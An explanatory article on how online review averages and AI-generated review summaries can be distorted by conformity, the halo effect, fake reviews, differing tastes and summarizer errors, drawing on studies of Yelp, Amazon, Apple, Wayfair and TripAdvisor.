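The adjusted average processes a restaurant's ratings in order. It corrects each rating for the reviewer's estimated stringency and the influence of earlier ratings, then moves its estimate of quality part of the way towards the corrected rating. It moves the estimate further when the reviewer is more accurate or when a long time has passed since the previous rating. With the amounts of noise and drift that Dai and colleagues estimated, the newest review of a restaurant that gets one a month would eventually count for about 8% of the estimate, compared with 2% in a plain average of 50 reviews.

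How much this changes depends on a question that the data can't answer. Ratings of a typical restaurant decline in the years after its first review, either because later reviewers are harsher or because the restaurant gets worse. Dai and colleagues calculated the adjusted average both ways:

| Explanation of the decline | Restaurants whose plain average is off by more than 0.15 stars | Off by more than 0.25 stars | Usual direction of the plain average's error |
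|---|---|---|---|
| Later reviewers are harsher | 41% | 19% | Too low |
| Restaurants get worse | 19% | 5% | Too high |

Dai and colleagues expect the correct explanation to fall somewhere between the two. A site that picked the wrong explanation would adjust many restaurants' ratings in the wrong direction. Conformity contributes little to these figures, which come mainly from changes in quality and the downward trend.

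The table shows how far the two averages disagree, but not whether the adjusted one is more accurate, because Dai and colleagues had no independent measure of restaurant quality. In their simulations the adjusted average came closer to true quality, but they had generated the ratings from their own model. Of the 239 people they surveyed, 87% wanted newer reviews to count for more, but only 26% wanted extra weight for reviewers with complete profiles.

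The model also covers only people who have decided to write a review, so it can't fully correct for those who never went to the restaurant, or who went and wrote nothing. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that a plain average is more transparent. Yelp sells advertising to restaurants, so if it used a complicated formula, people could accuse it of favouring its advertisers.

### When people read the summary before they rate

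AI summaries can create the same loop as a displayed average. People read a summary, form an opinion partly from it and write something that goes into the next summary. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, built a mathematical model of this loop. Each person starts with one private impression of some unknown quantity, equal to the truth plus independent noise. The ideal result is the plain average of all these impressions. From then on, everything changes by two rules:

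new AI output = r × old AI output + (1 − r) × weighted average of people's current beliefs

new belief = (1 − b) × average belief of the person's contacts + b × AI output

The training weights in the first rule determine how much each group's beliefs count in the AI's data. A low r means the AI updates quickly, and b is how much a person relies on the AI. Everyone eventually arrives at the same belief. The learning gap is the distance between this belief and the ideal result, and the AI helps if it makes the gap smaller.

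Even without AI, a majority can have too much influence on the final belief. Suppose one group makes up two thirds of the population. If everyone mixes freely, its impressions get two thirds of the weight, as they should. If people are ten times as likely to be connected to a member of their own group as to a member of the other, the majority's weight rises to 78%, because majority members hear little from the minority while minority members still hear a fair amount from the majority.

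Acemoglu and colleagues ask whether any fixed training weights would help across a range of situations, since a developer rarely knows how segregated people are or how much each group relies on the AI. They prove that practically no weights help in every situation if the AI updates faster than a certain threshold, while a whole range of weights does if it updates more slowly. An AI that updates quickly learns from beliefs that group divisions and its own earlier output have already distorted, and then passes the distortion on, a feedback loop that slower updating weakens.

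This test is strict because the same weights must work for every combination of reliance, even when one group follows the AI almost completely and the other nearly ignores it. If both groups rely on it equally, the model's formula implies that weighting each group by its share of the population narrows the gap at any updating speed. The danger of fast updating therefore depends on uneven reliance that the developer can't predict. The threshold also doesn't translate into a number of days or weeks between updates.

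Giving a minority extra weight to offset the majority's excess influence can backfire. The figures below apply the formula to a case where the minority is one third of the population and gets 60% of the training weight. Both groups give the AI 10% of the weight in their beliefs, and r is 0.5. The ideal weight for the majority is 67%.

| How much likelier a link within a group is than one between groups | Majority's weight without AI | Majority's weight with AI |
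|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 67% | 62% |
| 4 times | 75% | 66% |
| 10 times | 78% | 63% |
| 100 times | 80% | 47% |

In a well-mixed population there is nothing to correct, so giving the minority extra weight causes an error. With moderate segregation, the extra weight offsets most of the majority's advantage. With extreme segregation, the AI becomes almost the only link between the groups, so its training weights largely decide the outcome, and the majority ends up with far too little influence. Giving the majority more than 80% of the training weight always increases the learning gap in this population, and this effect grows with segregation.

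Acemoglu and colleagues also compare one global AI aggregator with several local ones. In this version of their model, there are two topics, and each group has first-hand knowledge of only one. Each local aggregator covers one topic and is trained on input from the group that knows that topic, which also relies on the aggregator more than the other group does. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that local aggregators improve learning on both topics compared with having none, and that replacing them with a single global one makes learning worse on at least one topic. The global aggregator uses the same training weights for both topics, so it can't give more weight to the informed group on both.

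Part of this advantage is built into the comparison, because the local aggregators know from the start who is informed. The proof also doesn't cover a global system that adjusts its weights to the topic. For reviews, the result supports a fairly modest approach, such as basing a summary of a hotel's wheelchair access mainly on reviews from guests who used a wheelchair.

The advice to update slowly comes from a model in which the truth never changes and nobody receives new information after the start, so fast updating has no benefit. On Yelp, restaurants change and new diners bring new experiences, so there is still a case for giving recent ratings more weight. An aggregator could respond quickly to first-hand reports and give little weight to opinions that people may have taken from its own summaries, if it can tell them apart.

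The model also assumes that people's first impressions are unbiased, so it covers only the errors that arise when people influence one another. If everyone's first impression of a hotel were half a star too high, the model's ideal result would also be half a star too high, and an aggregator with no learning gap would still report the full error.

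## How an overall impression changes every separate score

The halo effect occurs when a person's overall impression of something, or one striking trait, influences the scores they give its other traits. A guest who enjoyed her stay may give a hotel 5 stars for cleanliness without having looked closely at the bathroom. If an aggregator then reports that guests praise the hotel's staff, cleanliness and food, it may be counting the same overall impression three times.

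### Influence or a real link

The psychologist Edward Thorndike named the halo effect in 1920. *Procedures in employment psychology*, a textbook, cites his figures for one judge who rated 137 aviation cadets. The judge's scores for intelligence correlated at 0.58 with those for leadership, 0.51 with physique and 0.64 with character, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. The textbook treats high correlations between unrelated abilities as a sign that a judge gives people he likes high scores on everything.

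However, a correlation between separate scores doesn't prove that an overall impression changed them. Nisbett and Wilson point out in *The Halo Effect* (1977) that people with pleasant personalities may really be better-looking on average. Similarly, a good manager may make a hotel both clean and friendly, and an accurate guest would then score it high on both. Differences in taste can also produce a correlation. In Nisbett and Wilson's example, a football player likes hearty men and admires brawn, while a drama student likes wit and a lean look. If hearty men tend to be brawny and witty men lean, each student's scores for likeability and looks will correlate, even though neither judgment influenced the other.

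Nisbett and Wilson therefore changed the overall impression and kept the traits the same. They filmed two interviews with one lecturer, a Belgian who spoke English with a marked accent. In one he was warm and respectful towards students, and in the other he was cold and distrustful. Each of 118 students watched one version. On an 8-point scale, students' liking for him averaged 5.48 after the warm interview and 3.18 after the cold one. Most students who saw the warm version found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. About half of the first group found his accent irritating, compared with a large majority of the second.

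The lecturer might have smiled more in the warm interview. To check, Nisbett and Wilson showed both films without sound to 34 other students, who rated his appearance and mannerisms almost the same in each. The silent films can't rule out a change in his accent, so the evidence on that trait is weaker. The students who heard the interviews rated how appealing they found each trait, and people may sincerely enjoy an accent more when they like the speaker. Their ratings would then be accurate reports of their feelings but poor evidence about the accent itself.

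The students did not notice the influence. Most said that how much they liked the lecturer had not affected their other ratings, and those who saw the cold version believed that his accent, looks and mannerisms had made them like him less. A review site therefore can't measure the halo effect by asking reviewers whether it affected their scores.

### Rating one criterion at a time

Another kind of experiment changes how people give scores. In *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment*, Ito and Kashima (2024) paid workers on a Japanese crowdsourcing site to judge the writing in 50 restaurant reviews and 36 personal profiles. The workers scored coherence, organization, writing style, readability and overall quality from 1 to 5. In some tasks they scored a single criterion, and in others they scored all five at once.

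When workers scored the criteria together, the halo effect made each worker's scores for a given text more alike. The average variance of those scores fell from 0.538 to 0.338 for the restaurant reviews and from 0.558 to 0.404 for the profiles. The average score hardly changed.

Some of the fall probably has other causes. Workers who scored everything at once gave fewer 1s and 5s, and their scores for different texts on the same criterion also became more alike. The single-criterion tasks appeared on different days, so changes in a worker's mood or strictness could have added to the variance. Such changes are common. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (Elangovan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which 65% of users changed their ratings when they rated the same items again soon afterwards.

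Other features of the experiment could hide part of the halo effect. A worker who sees only the question about readability can still answer from an overall impression, and many workers took part in both conditions. Ito and Kashima give conflicting accounts of which condition came first, so it is unclear which condition earlier tasks could have influenced more.

### Correcting the scores with a model

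Ito and Kashima also tried to remove the halo effect after collecting the scores. Their basic model treats each score as a sum:

score = quality of the text + difference for this criterion + worker's leniency + usual level of this criterion + noise.

They then changed this model in two ways. The first replaces the text's quality and the worker's leniency with the worker's personal impression of the text, which varies randomly around the sum of the two. If a worker dislikes a text and gives it five low scores, the model can attribute all five to one bad impression instead of treating them as five independent findings. The second assumes a worker's scores are equally noisy on every criterion.

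Nobody knows the true quality of these texts, so Ito and Kashima used the average of 100 single-criterion ratings instead. They tested how well each model could recover the texts' ranking from the scores of five to ten workers who had rated all the criteria at once. With both changes, the rank correlation for general quality, averaged over the six panel sizes, rose from 0.42 to 0.64 for the reviews but only from 0.71 to 0.74 for the profiles.

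The corrected model was much less reliable on the separate criteria, the scores that the halo effect distorts most. It beat the basic model in 21 of 30 comparisons for the reviews but only 10 of 30 for the profiles. A version with only the personal impression did better, beating the basic model in 26 comparisons for the reviews and 17 for the profiles. The results also varied erratically. For example, the basic model's correlation for the reviews was 0.64 with seven workers and 0.31 with ten, so small differences between models mean little.

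One likely reason for the weak results is that the model treats an impression as an amount added to all of a worker's scores. It can remove that amount, but it doesn't restore the differences between criteria that the halo effect has shrunk.

### Why the scores alone cannot fix the size of the halo effect

A simple formula does include this shrinking:

observed score = (1 − h) × trait + h × overall impression.

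Here h is the strength of the halo effect, from 0 (no effect) to 1 (scores reflect only the overall impression). Suppose a hotel deserves 4.5 for cleanliness and 3.5 for friendliness, and guests' overall impression is 4. If h is 0.5, they give it 4.25 for cleanliness and 3.75 for friendliness, so the gap shrinks from 1 star to half a star.

The halo effect multiplies every such gap by 1 − h, so it multiplies the variance across traits by (1 − h)². If the halo effect caused all of the fall in variance in Ito and Kashima's experiment and did not affect the single-criterion ratings, h was about 0.21 for the reviews and 0.15 for the profiles.

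A site that knew h and the overall impression could recover each trait:

trait = (observed score − h × overall impression) / (1 − h).

But h cannot be determined from the scores. The table below shows three hotels' scores for cleanliness and friendliness, in that order, assuming that the overall impression is the average of the two traits.

| Hotel | Scores on the site | True traits if h is 0 | True traits if h is 0.5 | Scores minus the hotel's average |
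|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.25 and 3.75 | 4.25 and 3.75 | 4.5 and 3.5 | +0.25 and −0.25 |
| B | 2.5 and 3.5 | 2.5 and 3.5 | 2 and 4 | −0.5 and +0.5 |
| C | 2.25 and 1.75 | 2.25 and 1.75 | 2.5 and 1.5 | +0.25 and −0.25 |
| Correlation between the traits | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.14 | −1 |

Both explanations fit the scores perfectly. If h is 0, clean hotels really are friendlier, and if it is 0.5, the two traits are almost unrelated. Scores from more hotels or more guests would not show which explanation is right.

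The last column shows the result of subtracting each hotel's average to remove everything its scores have in common. The two remaining numbers are always exact opposites, so cleaner hotels appear less friendly. With five equally variable traits, the remaining correlations average −0.25. The subtraction removes the halo effect, but it also removes any real link between the traits, including the one that good management creates.

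Individual ratings contain a little more information than averages. If one guest gives high scores for everything and others at the same hotel do not, the hotel's quality can't explain the difference, although the guest may have had a better room. But if all the guests share an impression, its effect on their scores looks exactly like the effect of real quality.

Estimates of the halo effect in essay scores can depend heavily on the method. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) subtracted from each score the value predicted by the essay's estimated quality and the rater's severity, then treated the remaining correlation between criteria as the halo effect. For the same trained human raters, the estimates ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 when calculated from human scores alone, and from 0.36 to 0.59 when AI judges' scores were included. The planned comparison suggested that AI judges might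 have a stronger halo effect than people, but it used different essays and criteria for the two groups. When both scored the same essays on the same traits, no AI judge showed a stronger halo effect than the more halo-prone of the two human raters. Sunkavalli considers it unresolved whether AI judges have a stronger halo effect than people.

### What can reveal it

Using separate raters for each trait can supply some of the missing information. If different guests score cleanliness and friendliness, one guest's good mood can't raise both scores. But separate raters don't remove impressions that everyone shares. Students who saw only the cold lecturer would probably have disliked his accent even if it had been the only thing they rated.

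An experiment that changes one trait for a random group can also measure the halo effect. Suppose a hotel sends a random half of its guests to a receptionist who is truly 1 star friendlier, and nothing else changes. If the overall impression is the average of friendliness and cleanliness, it rises by half a star for those guests, and the halo effect should raise their cleanliness scores by h × 0.5. If those scores rose by 0.1, h would be 0.2.

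Such tests are easier with text. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes a test in which language models rated a business model after reading that Peter Thiel, Elon Musk or an unknown person backed it. The famous names changed the ratings by 12 to 13 percentage points. Not all of that change was necessarily a mistake, since an experienced investor's support may be some evidence of a good business.

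An outside measure can help detect the halo effect. If guests give hotels with friendly staff higher cleanliness scores than inspection results justify, the halo effect is a likely explanation. The inspector must not know how friendly the staff are, or the same effect may bias the inspection.

### Fluent answers that seem more accurate

Readers often judge text that is easy to read as more likely to be true. This can be a useful shortcut when fluent writing takes knowledge and effort, but AI now lets people produce it with very little of either, as *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) explains. Elangovan and colleagues classify mistaking fluency for truth as a halo effect, because a good impression of the language raises the score for accuracy.

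In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested a related trait, assertiveness. They used hidden instructions to make AI models answer either authoritatively or cautiously, and asked paid raters to mark errors. The researchers also checked a subset of the answers themselves. The raters missed more factual errors in assertive answers than in cautious ones. They also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer.

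A bad impression also affected separate scores. When Hosking and colleagues showed raters an answer to a different question, the raters correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual and more self-contradictory. Neither trait depends on the question, and the researchers had told the raters to judge facts in absolute terms. The tests of assertiveness used the researchers' own judgment as the standard and AI models from 2023. The raters' error can still matter for current systems, because a reward model trained on such ratings may learn to score confident answers as more accurate.

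Newer experiments have varied what people read about an answer or a model, rather than the writing itself. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), participants rated the accuracy of answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine that were labeled as high or low confidence. Both labels appeared on correct and incorrect answers. The average rating was 3.77 with a high-confidence label and 3.62 with a low one, a gap about as large as the one between correct and incorrect answers. This is not a pure halo effect, because it is reasonable to give a confidence label some weight. But if an aggregator collected these ratings, they would reflect the labels about as much as the correctness of the answers.

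Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, gave each of 162 people one of six AI models and a description of it that was sometimes false. Before using the model, people whose description overstated its ability rated its intelligence 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 for people whose description understated it. The gap narrowed after three tasks but did not close, even though the people with overstated descriptions had weaker models on average. The quality of their finished work depended on the real model, not the description. GPT-5 scored that work, and its scores agreed with human raters' scores about as well as those agreed with one another.

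### Preventing the effect when collecting evaluations

Changing the questions can prevent errors that later adjustment can't reliably undo. Elangovan and colleagues recommend splitting an AI answer into single facts and checking each one, instead of asking raters for an accuracy score from 1 to 5. A rater who has to check whether a drug's maximum dose is 40 milligrams is less likely to reward good prose. Of the 19 papers they sampled from leading medical journals, 9 had used agreement scales to measure factual accuracy and completeness.

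Ito and Kashima paid 2 cents for a score on one criterion and 5 cents for all five together, so a full set of separate scores cost twice as much. A review site could instead ask each guest about one randomly chosen trait. With five traits and 500 guests, each trait would get 100 ratings instead of 500. If the noise in individual ratings has a spread of 1 star, the average would have about 0.10 stars of noise instead of 0.04. If h is 0.2 and the overall impression is 1.5 stars above a hotel's true cleanliness, the halo effect adds 0.3 stars to the cleanliness score. The extra noise is worth accepting if asking a single question removes much of that error, though it can't remove the effect of an impression that all the guests share.

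Having AI judges score each criterion separately is already a recommended practice, so the main tests in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) had language models do this. Sunkavalli tested the practice with six cheaper models. Scoring each criterion in a separate call cut the median halo estimate from 0.31 to 0.16, and the estimate fell for five of the six models. A lower correlation between the scores does not by itself prove that they became more accurate.

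Most aggregators summarize reviews they did not collect. The developers of a system that summarizes ten years of hotel reviews can't go back and ask each guest about cleanliness alone. They could estimate h in a small experiment with new guests and use the formula to adjust the old scores, with each guest's overall star rating as the impression. If the true h is 0.2, the adjustment brings the scores closer to the traits only when their estimate is below one third, and nobody can check whether guests ten years ago had the same h as the new guests.

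Developers can still avoid adding a second halo effect when a language model scores old reviews for cleanliness, service and food. If they ask about each trait in a separate call, the model is less likely to let one impression affect every score, but a guest's exaggerated praise for the bathroom remains in the review.

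## What a faithful summary of reviews has to preserve

Most shops lack the information they would need to remove conformity or the halo effect from old reviews. An aggregator that only reports what reviewers expressed doesn't need that information, but its developers still have to choose what to keep, because a summary is far shorter than the reviews. A summary can be faithful to the wording of the reviews, the proportions of opinion, the range of disagreement or the reasons reviewers give, and keeping one often means losing another.

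### Ten reviews of a blender

Suppose a blender has these ten reviews, which average 3.5 stars:

| Stars | Review |
|---|---|
| 5 | Very powerful. Crushes ice in seconds. |
| 5 | Powerful and easy to clean. |
| 5 | Powerful motor, silky soups. |
| 5 | So easy to clean. |
| 4 | Powerful but loud. |
| 4 | Good smoothies, though it's loud. |
| 3 | Does the job. Loud. |
| 2 | So loud that it wakes the baby. |
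| 1 | The lid came off and hot soup burned my hand. |
| 1 | Died after three weeks. |

Each of the following summaries is accurate in one respect:

| Summary | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| "Crushes ice in seconds." "Powerful motor." "So easy to clean." | Wording | Proportions, range |
| Six of ten customers gave it 4 or 5 stars. | Proportions | Reasons |
| Some customers love it and others hate it. | Range | Proportions, reasons |
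| Customers like its power but find it loud. | The commonest reasons | Range, rarer reasons |

The string of quotations uses customers' own words, but only from 5-star reviews, so a reader would expect a much better blender than the reviews as a whole describe. "Some customers love it and others hate it" would be just as true if nine customers loved it and one hated it. The average of 3.5 doesn't show the range of ratings, since five 3s and five 4s would give the same figure without any reports of burns or breakdowns.

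With ten reviews, a slightly longer summary can do better: "Six of ten customers give it 4 or 5 stars, mostly for its power. Four find it loud. One reports a burn from a loose lid, and another's blender stopped working after three weeks." A set of 10,000 reviews would contain far too many separate complaints to list, so the developers would need a rule for choosing among them.

Besides the obvious rule of counting mentions, a summary can rank topics by their impact on the star rating. Amazon's *getItemReviewTopics*, a documentation page for sellers' software, offers both ways to sort a product's most positive and most negative topics. One simple measure of impact is how much the average would change without the reviews that mention a topic. Leaving out the four reviews that mention noise raises the average of the blender's ten reviews from 3.5 to 3.67, while leaving out the single review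 about the lid raises it to 3.78. Noise is therefore the main complaint by mentions, but the lid ranks above it by impact, and neither ranking corrects anyone's opinion.

### How shops choose what to mention

Amazon bases its review summaries on how often customers mention each point. Since 2019, it has also let customers leave a star rating without writing anything. Those ratings count towards the average but don't affect the summary.

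*Going beyond AI assistants*, an article from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, describes summarizing reviews in two stages. Conventional machine-learning models extract keywords and classify sentiment, then a small language model writes the summary. Shoppers also see a list of features marked with a green check for positive sentiment, an orange minus sign for negative or gray for neutral, and can open the reviews behind each one.

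Zhai and Ching (2026), in *AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews*, pieced together more of the process from public sources. By their account, the system picks the keywords that appear in the most reviews, classifies each mention as positive or negative, and combines the mentions into one label per keyword. Reviews that mention none of the chosen keywords have no effect.

If the keywords for the blender were power, noise and cleaning, the summary would leave out both 1-star reviews and cover only eight reviews that average 4.1 stars, instead of ten that average 3.5. The labels also lose information. If a keyword turns green whenever most mentions are positive, a feature that 55% of reviewers like looks the same as one that 95% like.

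After choosing topics, Apple also makes sure that the selected statements are consistent with the app's overall ratings, so an app with an average of 3.5 should not get a summary made up entirely of praise. This preserves the balance of opinion better than counting mentions alone, but a summary can match the average and still omit a rare, serious fault. Apple trained the model that writes the final text on summaries by human experts, then on pairs of the model's drafts and human-edited versions, chosen mainly to teach Apple's preferred style.

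The furniture retailer Wayfair shows shoppers more of the underlying numbers. *End-to-End Aspect-Guided Review Summarization at Scale* (2025) describes how Wayfair's system extracts aspects, such as comfort or ease of assembly, and the sentiment about each. The summary covers the five most frequent aspects, and shoppers can see how many reviews mention each. Wayfair's researchers also released 11.8 million reviews of 92,000 products, with the extracted aspects and finished summaries, so outsiders can compare the summaries with what customers wrote.

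### Errors that the summarizer adds

A language model can select the right reviews and still change their tone. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four models summarize 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 news interviews, one text at a time. Another model classified each original and its summary as positive, neutral or negative. The two classifications differed in 21.86% of cases. The published version, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), reports 26.42%, averaged over a larger set of models.

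When summarizing product reviews, the four models seem mainly to have flattened strong opinions, which distorts the range of disagreement more than the average. The most common change for all four was from positive to neutral. With GPT-3.5-turbo, 7.9% of the summaries were more positive than the review and 8.1% were less positive. These detailed figures, from the first version of the paper, don't show the positive lean that ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy* reports. But they are percentages of all reviews, and Amazon reviews are mostly positive, so a negative review may still have been more likely to lose its tone than a positive one.

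Some summaries also gave too much weight to the start of a review. Alessa and colleagues split each review into thirds and measured how similar the summary was to each part. In 5% to 8% of cases, the summary was clearly closer to the beginning than to the middle. This matters when a review starts with praise and ends with a complaint. ScienceBlog describes a customer who praised a tablet's apps, then complained about its storage, connection and battery, and ended by saying they would return it. The AI summary presented the faults as minor drawbacks alongside the tablet's strengths, so it didn't convey the customer's overall verdict.

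Such changes can affect what people buy. In an experiment with 70 people, those who read AI summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the original reviews. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* calls this a 32% increase, but it is an increase of 32 percentage points, or about 62% in relative terms. The researchers chose examples with extreme changes in tone, such as from negative to positive, so the result indicates the harm from a badly distorted summary. A typical summary probably has a much smaller effect.

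The researchers also tried 18 ways to prevent these errors, including telling the model not to alter the sentiment and summarizing each third of a text separately, but none worked for every model. All the models they tested are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so current systems may well have lower error rates.

In *Soft Deception by Design*, Quan and Shen (2026) compared the AI summaries TripAdvisor shows travelers for 905 hotels in 21 US cities with 96,630 customer reviews, scoring the sentiment of each text from −1 to +1. The summaries averaged 0.94 and the reviews 0.71. The gap was largest at hotels with low ratings or few reviews, and reached about 0.45 at low-quality hotels. Quan and Shen suggest that language models default to a positive tone when reviews give them little information.

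Their measuring tool could produce much of this pattern by itself. Quan and Shen used VADER, a program that adds up scores for the emotional words in a text and converts the total, x, into

sentiment = x / √(x² + 15).

The formula pushes texts with many emotional words towards −1 or +1. Suppose six reviews of a hotel each total +8 and four each total −8. The positive ones score 0.90 and the negative ones −0.90, so the average is 0.18. If someone pasted all ten reviews into a single document, its total would be +16 and its score 0.97, far above the average even though the words are the same.

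The artificial gap also grows with disagreement among reviews. If each of the ten reviews had a total of +8, their average score would be 0.90 and the combined document would score almost 1, a gap of only 0.1. Hotels with low ratings tend to have more divided reviews, so VADER would show a larger gap for them even if the summaries were faithful. Quan and Shen list their use of VADER as a limitation. A fairer test would join random sentences from a hotel's reviews into a text as long as the summary and compare its score with the summary's. Until someone does this, the 0.23 gap is weak evidence that the summaries are more positive than the reviews.

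### Fake reviews

Choosing themes by frequency gives fake reviews extra influence. Some Amazon sellers recruit buyers on social media and refund the full price in return for a 5-star review. These buyers do purchase the product, so restricting summaries to verified purchases does not exclude their reviews. They have little personal experience to describe and tend to list general merits, so their reviews resemble one another.

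Suppose 20 of a product's 100 reviews are fake, and 16 of the fakes praise its quality. Only 16 of the 80 genuine reviews mention quality, and half of those are complaints. The fakes make up a fifth of the reviews but half of the mentions of quality. In a summary of all 100 reviews, 24 of the 32 mentions of quality, or 75%, would be positive, compared with 50% among genuine customers.

Zhai and Ching looked for this effect on Amazon. They couldn't tell for certain which reviews were fake, so they compared groups of products that were more or less likely to have them. They used products that Amazon sells itself as the cleaner group, because earlier research found that Amazon almost never manipulates reviews. They also used credibility grades from a review-checking service and fake reviews that other researchers had identified.

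The fake reviews were longer and more similar to one another than authentic ones, and more positive even at the same star rating. On suspect products, a larger share of reviews mentioned Amazon's chosen keywords, and the summaries were more positive relative to the average rating. These differences disappeared among expensive products, for which refunds cost sellers more and fake reviews are presumably rarer, so it is less likely that some other difference between the groups explains the result. After Amazon introduced the summaries, the sales ranks of its own products fell by around 10% relative to others, while those of suspect products rose by around 20%. The sales figures are harder to interpret because anything else that changed at the same time could have contributed.

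Supporters of faithful representation can accept the removal of fake reviews, because a paid-for opinion is not a customer's evaluation. But giving less weight to similar reviews would be a risky way to filter out fakes. If 50 honest customers report that a blender's lid comes off, their reviews will also be similar, and the rule would hide the fault.

Zhai and Ching warn that making the current method more accurate would increase the bias. A model that is better at finding common themes is also better at finding those that fake reviews share.

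### One average for people with different tastes

A summary can also mislead when every review is honest and accurate. In *Beyond the Stars*, Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto (2026) created small online markets for quizzes about celebrities. Each of 2,279 participants received £2.50 and could either keep it by doing a simple counting task or pay £1.70 for one of two quizzes, which earned them £0.45 for each correct answer, up to ten. Buyers could then rate their quiz from 1 to 5 stars.

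In some markets, one quiz was easier for everyone. In others, one quiz suited people under 30 and the other suited people over 50. In a pretest, people earned about £4 on the quiz for their own age group and about £2.40 on the other. In most versions of the experiment, participants arrived one at a time in groups of 30 and saw the ratings of those before them. Bohren and colleagues compared the last 15 people in each group with participants who had seen no ratings:

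| Tastes | What participants saw | Change in average earnings |
|---|---|---|
| The same for everyone | One average per quiz | +£0.43 |
| Different by age | One average per quiz | −£0.04 |
| Different by age | Separate averages for each age group | +£0.35 |
| Different by age | One average, hidden until a quiz had five ratings | −£0.05 |

Both small negative changes are indistinguishable from zero. A further 201 participants received a personal recommendation based mainly on their age, and it raised earnings by £0.31.

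There was no effect on average, but the effect differed between the age groups. For each star by which the displayed averages favored the younger people's quiz, younger participants earned £0.77 more. Older participants earned an estimated £0.19 less, but this figure is too uncertain to show that they lost money. The difference between the two groups' effects, £0.96 per star, is clearer. Bohren and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance, though it follows from their model.

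Ninety-seven percent of the people who took a quiz rated it, so missing opinions can't explain why the average failed. People gave higher ratings when they had earned more, as they should. The average failed because it combined ratings of how good the quiz was for younger people with ratings of how good it was for older people.

Hiding early ratings, which Lederrey and West had suggested as a remedy for conformity, didn't help here. It stopped the tastes of the first few participants from steering the market, but the outcome then depended on which quiz reached five ratings first.

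Separate averages change what each reader sees without altering anyone's rating, so they suit a faithful summary well. They were unusually easy to produce in the experiment because age largely determined which quiz suited a person, and Bohren and colleagues had excluded everyone between 30 and 50. A shop, however, has to find out which differences between customers matter for each product. Amazon already lets shoppers limit some clothing reviews to those from people of similar height and weight.

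When a shop knows nothing about its reviewers, the reasons they give can still help readers judge whether a review applies to them. Parents can see that "so loud that it wakes the baby" applies to them, and someone who lives alone can see that it may not. Summarizing such reviews as "mixed opinions on noise" removes the information that both need.

### Checking a summary against its reviews

Developers usually ask people to check whether a summary is faithful. Apple's raters assessed its summaries for safety, faithfulness to the reviews, writing, and usefulness for deciding whether to download the app. Apple required a unanimous vote on safety but only a majority on the other three.

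People may be too lenient when they check whether a summary is faithful. By the usual definition, a summary is faithful only if the source supports every sentence. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, suspected that people accept a summary when most of it is right. If one sentence in three is unsupported, the summary scores 0 by the usual definition, but its sentences average 0.67, which a rater might treat as good enough.

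The existing datasets contain only one human verdict per summary, so Zhang and colleagues had five language models judge each sentence. They combined each model's judgments by the strict rule and by averaging, and checked which agreed better with the human verdicts. Averaging agreed better for all five models on two datasets and for three of the five on the other two. With the largest model, for example, the correlation on one dataset was 0.47 for averaging and 0.39 for the strict rule.

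A model that wrongly rejects a few sentences would also make the strict rule look bad, because one rejected sentence fails the whole summary. Zhang and colleagues therefore checked 492 sentences by hand and found that the models' error rates were low enough for the method to work. Depending on the dataset, all five models rejected at least one sentence in 2% to 40% of the summaries that people had accepted. The researchers reviewed 78 such sentences and found that 61 were unfaithful.

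Some of the apparent leniency may come from the datasets. Their creators collected human judgments in different formats, and later researchers converted these to yes or no. A person who rated a summary 4 out of 5 for accuracy did not claim that every sentence was correct.

A majority vote does little to correct leniency that raters share. If each of three raters independently has a 60% chance of passing a summary with one false sentence, a majority will pass it 65% of the time. Requiring all three to pass a summary would cut that to 22%, but it would also reject more good summaries.

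Even a perfect check of every sentence would miss some unfaithful summaries. The three quotations about the blender would pass, because customers wrote all of them. To detect the missing complaints, a checker has to compare the proportion of praise in the summary with that in the reviews, and look for serious problems the summary leaves out.

### The argument against hidden corrections

The main argument for faithful representation concerns what readers believe about a summary:

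1. Readers take a summary as a report of what reviewers said.
2. Readers can discount biases that they know about.
3. If an aggregator secretly corrects a bias, readers can no longer discount it properly.
4. Therefore, an undisclosed correction misleads readers.

Companies encourage people to read summaries as reports. Digital Trends quotes an early Amazon example that ended with "AI-generated from the text of customer reviews". But Amazon also presents its summaries as a way for shoppers to judge whether a product is right for them, and some readers may care more about good advice than about an exact account of other people's opinions. *In Summary* (Nguyen and Schneider, 2026) proposes experiments on how AI summaries affect shoppers, including cases where a summary conflicts with the surrounding reviews. The results would be better evidence of what readers expect than a company's label.

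It is less clear that readers discount biases. Participants in the quiz experiment made some allowance for reliability, since a quiz's higher average rating influenced them more when it also had more ratings. But they followed the higher average about as often when tastes differed by age as when everyone's tastes were the same, even though this brought no clear benefit when tastes differed. The quizzes had neutral names and nobody had mentioned a problem, so participants had little reason to suspect one.

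Readers who know about a bias still need to know its size to correct for it. A shopper who has heard that online ratings run high can only guess how much to subtract. Even Dai and colleagues' detailed model of Yelp's ratings depended on an assumption they couldn't test.

Suppose a product deserves 4.1 stars, but conformity has raised its average to 4.4. Careful readers guess the size of the bias correctly and subtract 0.3 from any average they see, unless they know the site has already corrected it. Other readers take the number at face value.

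| What the site shows | What careful readers conclude | What other readers conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 4.4, uncorrected | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| 4.1, secretly corrected | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| 4.1, openly corrected | 4.1 | 4.1 |

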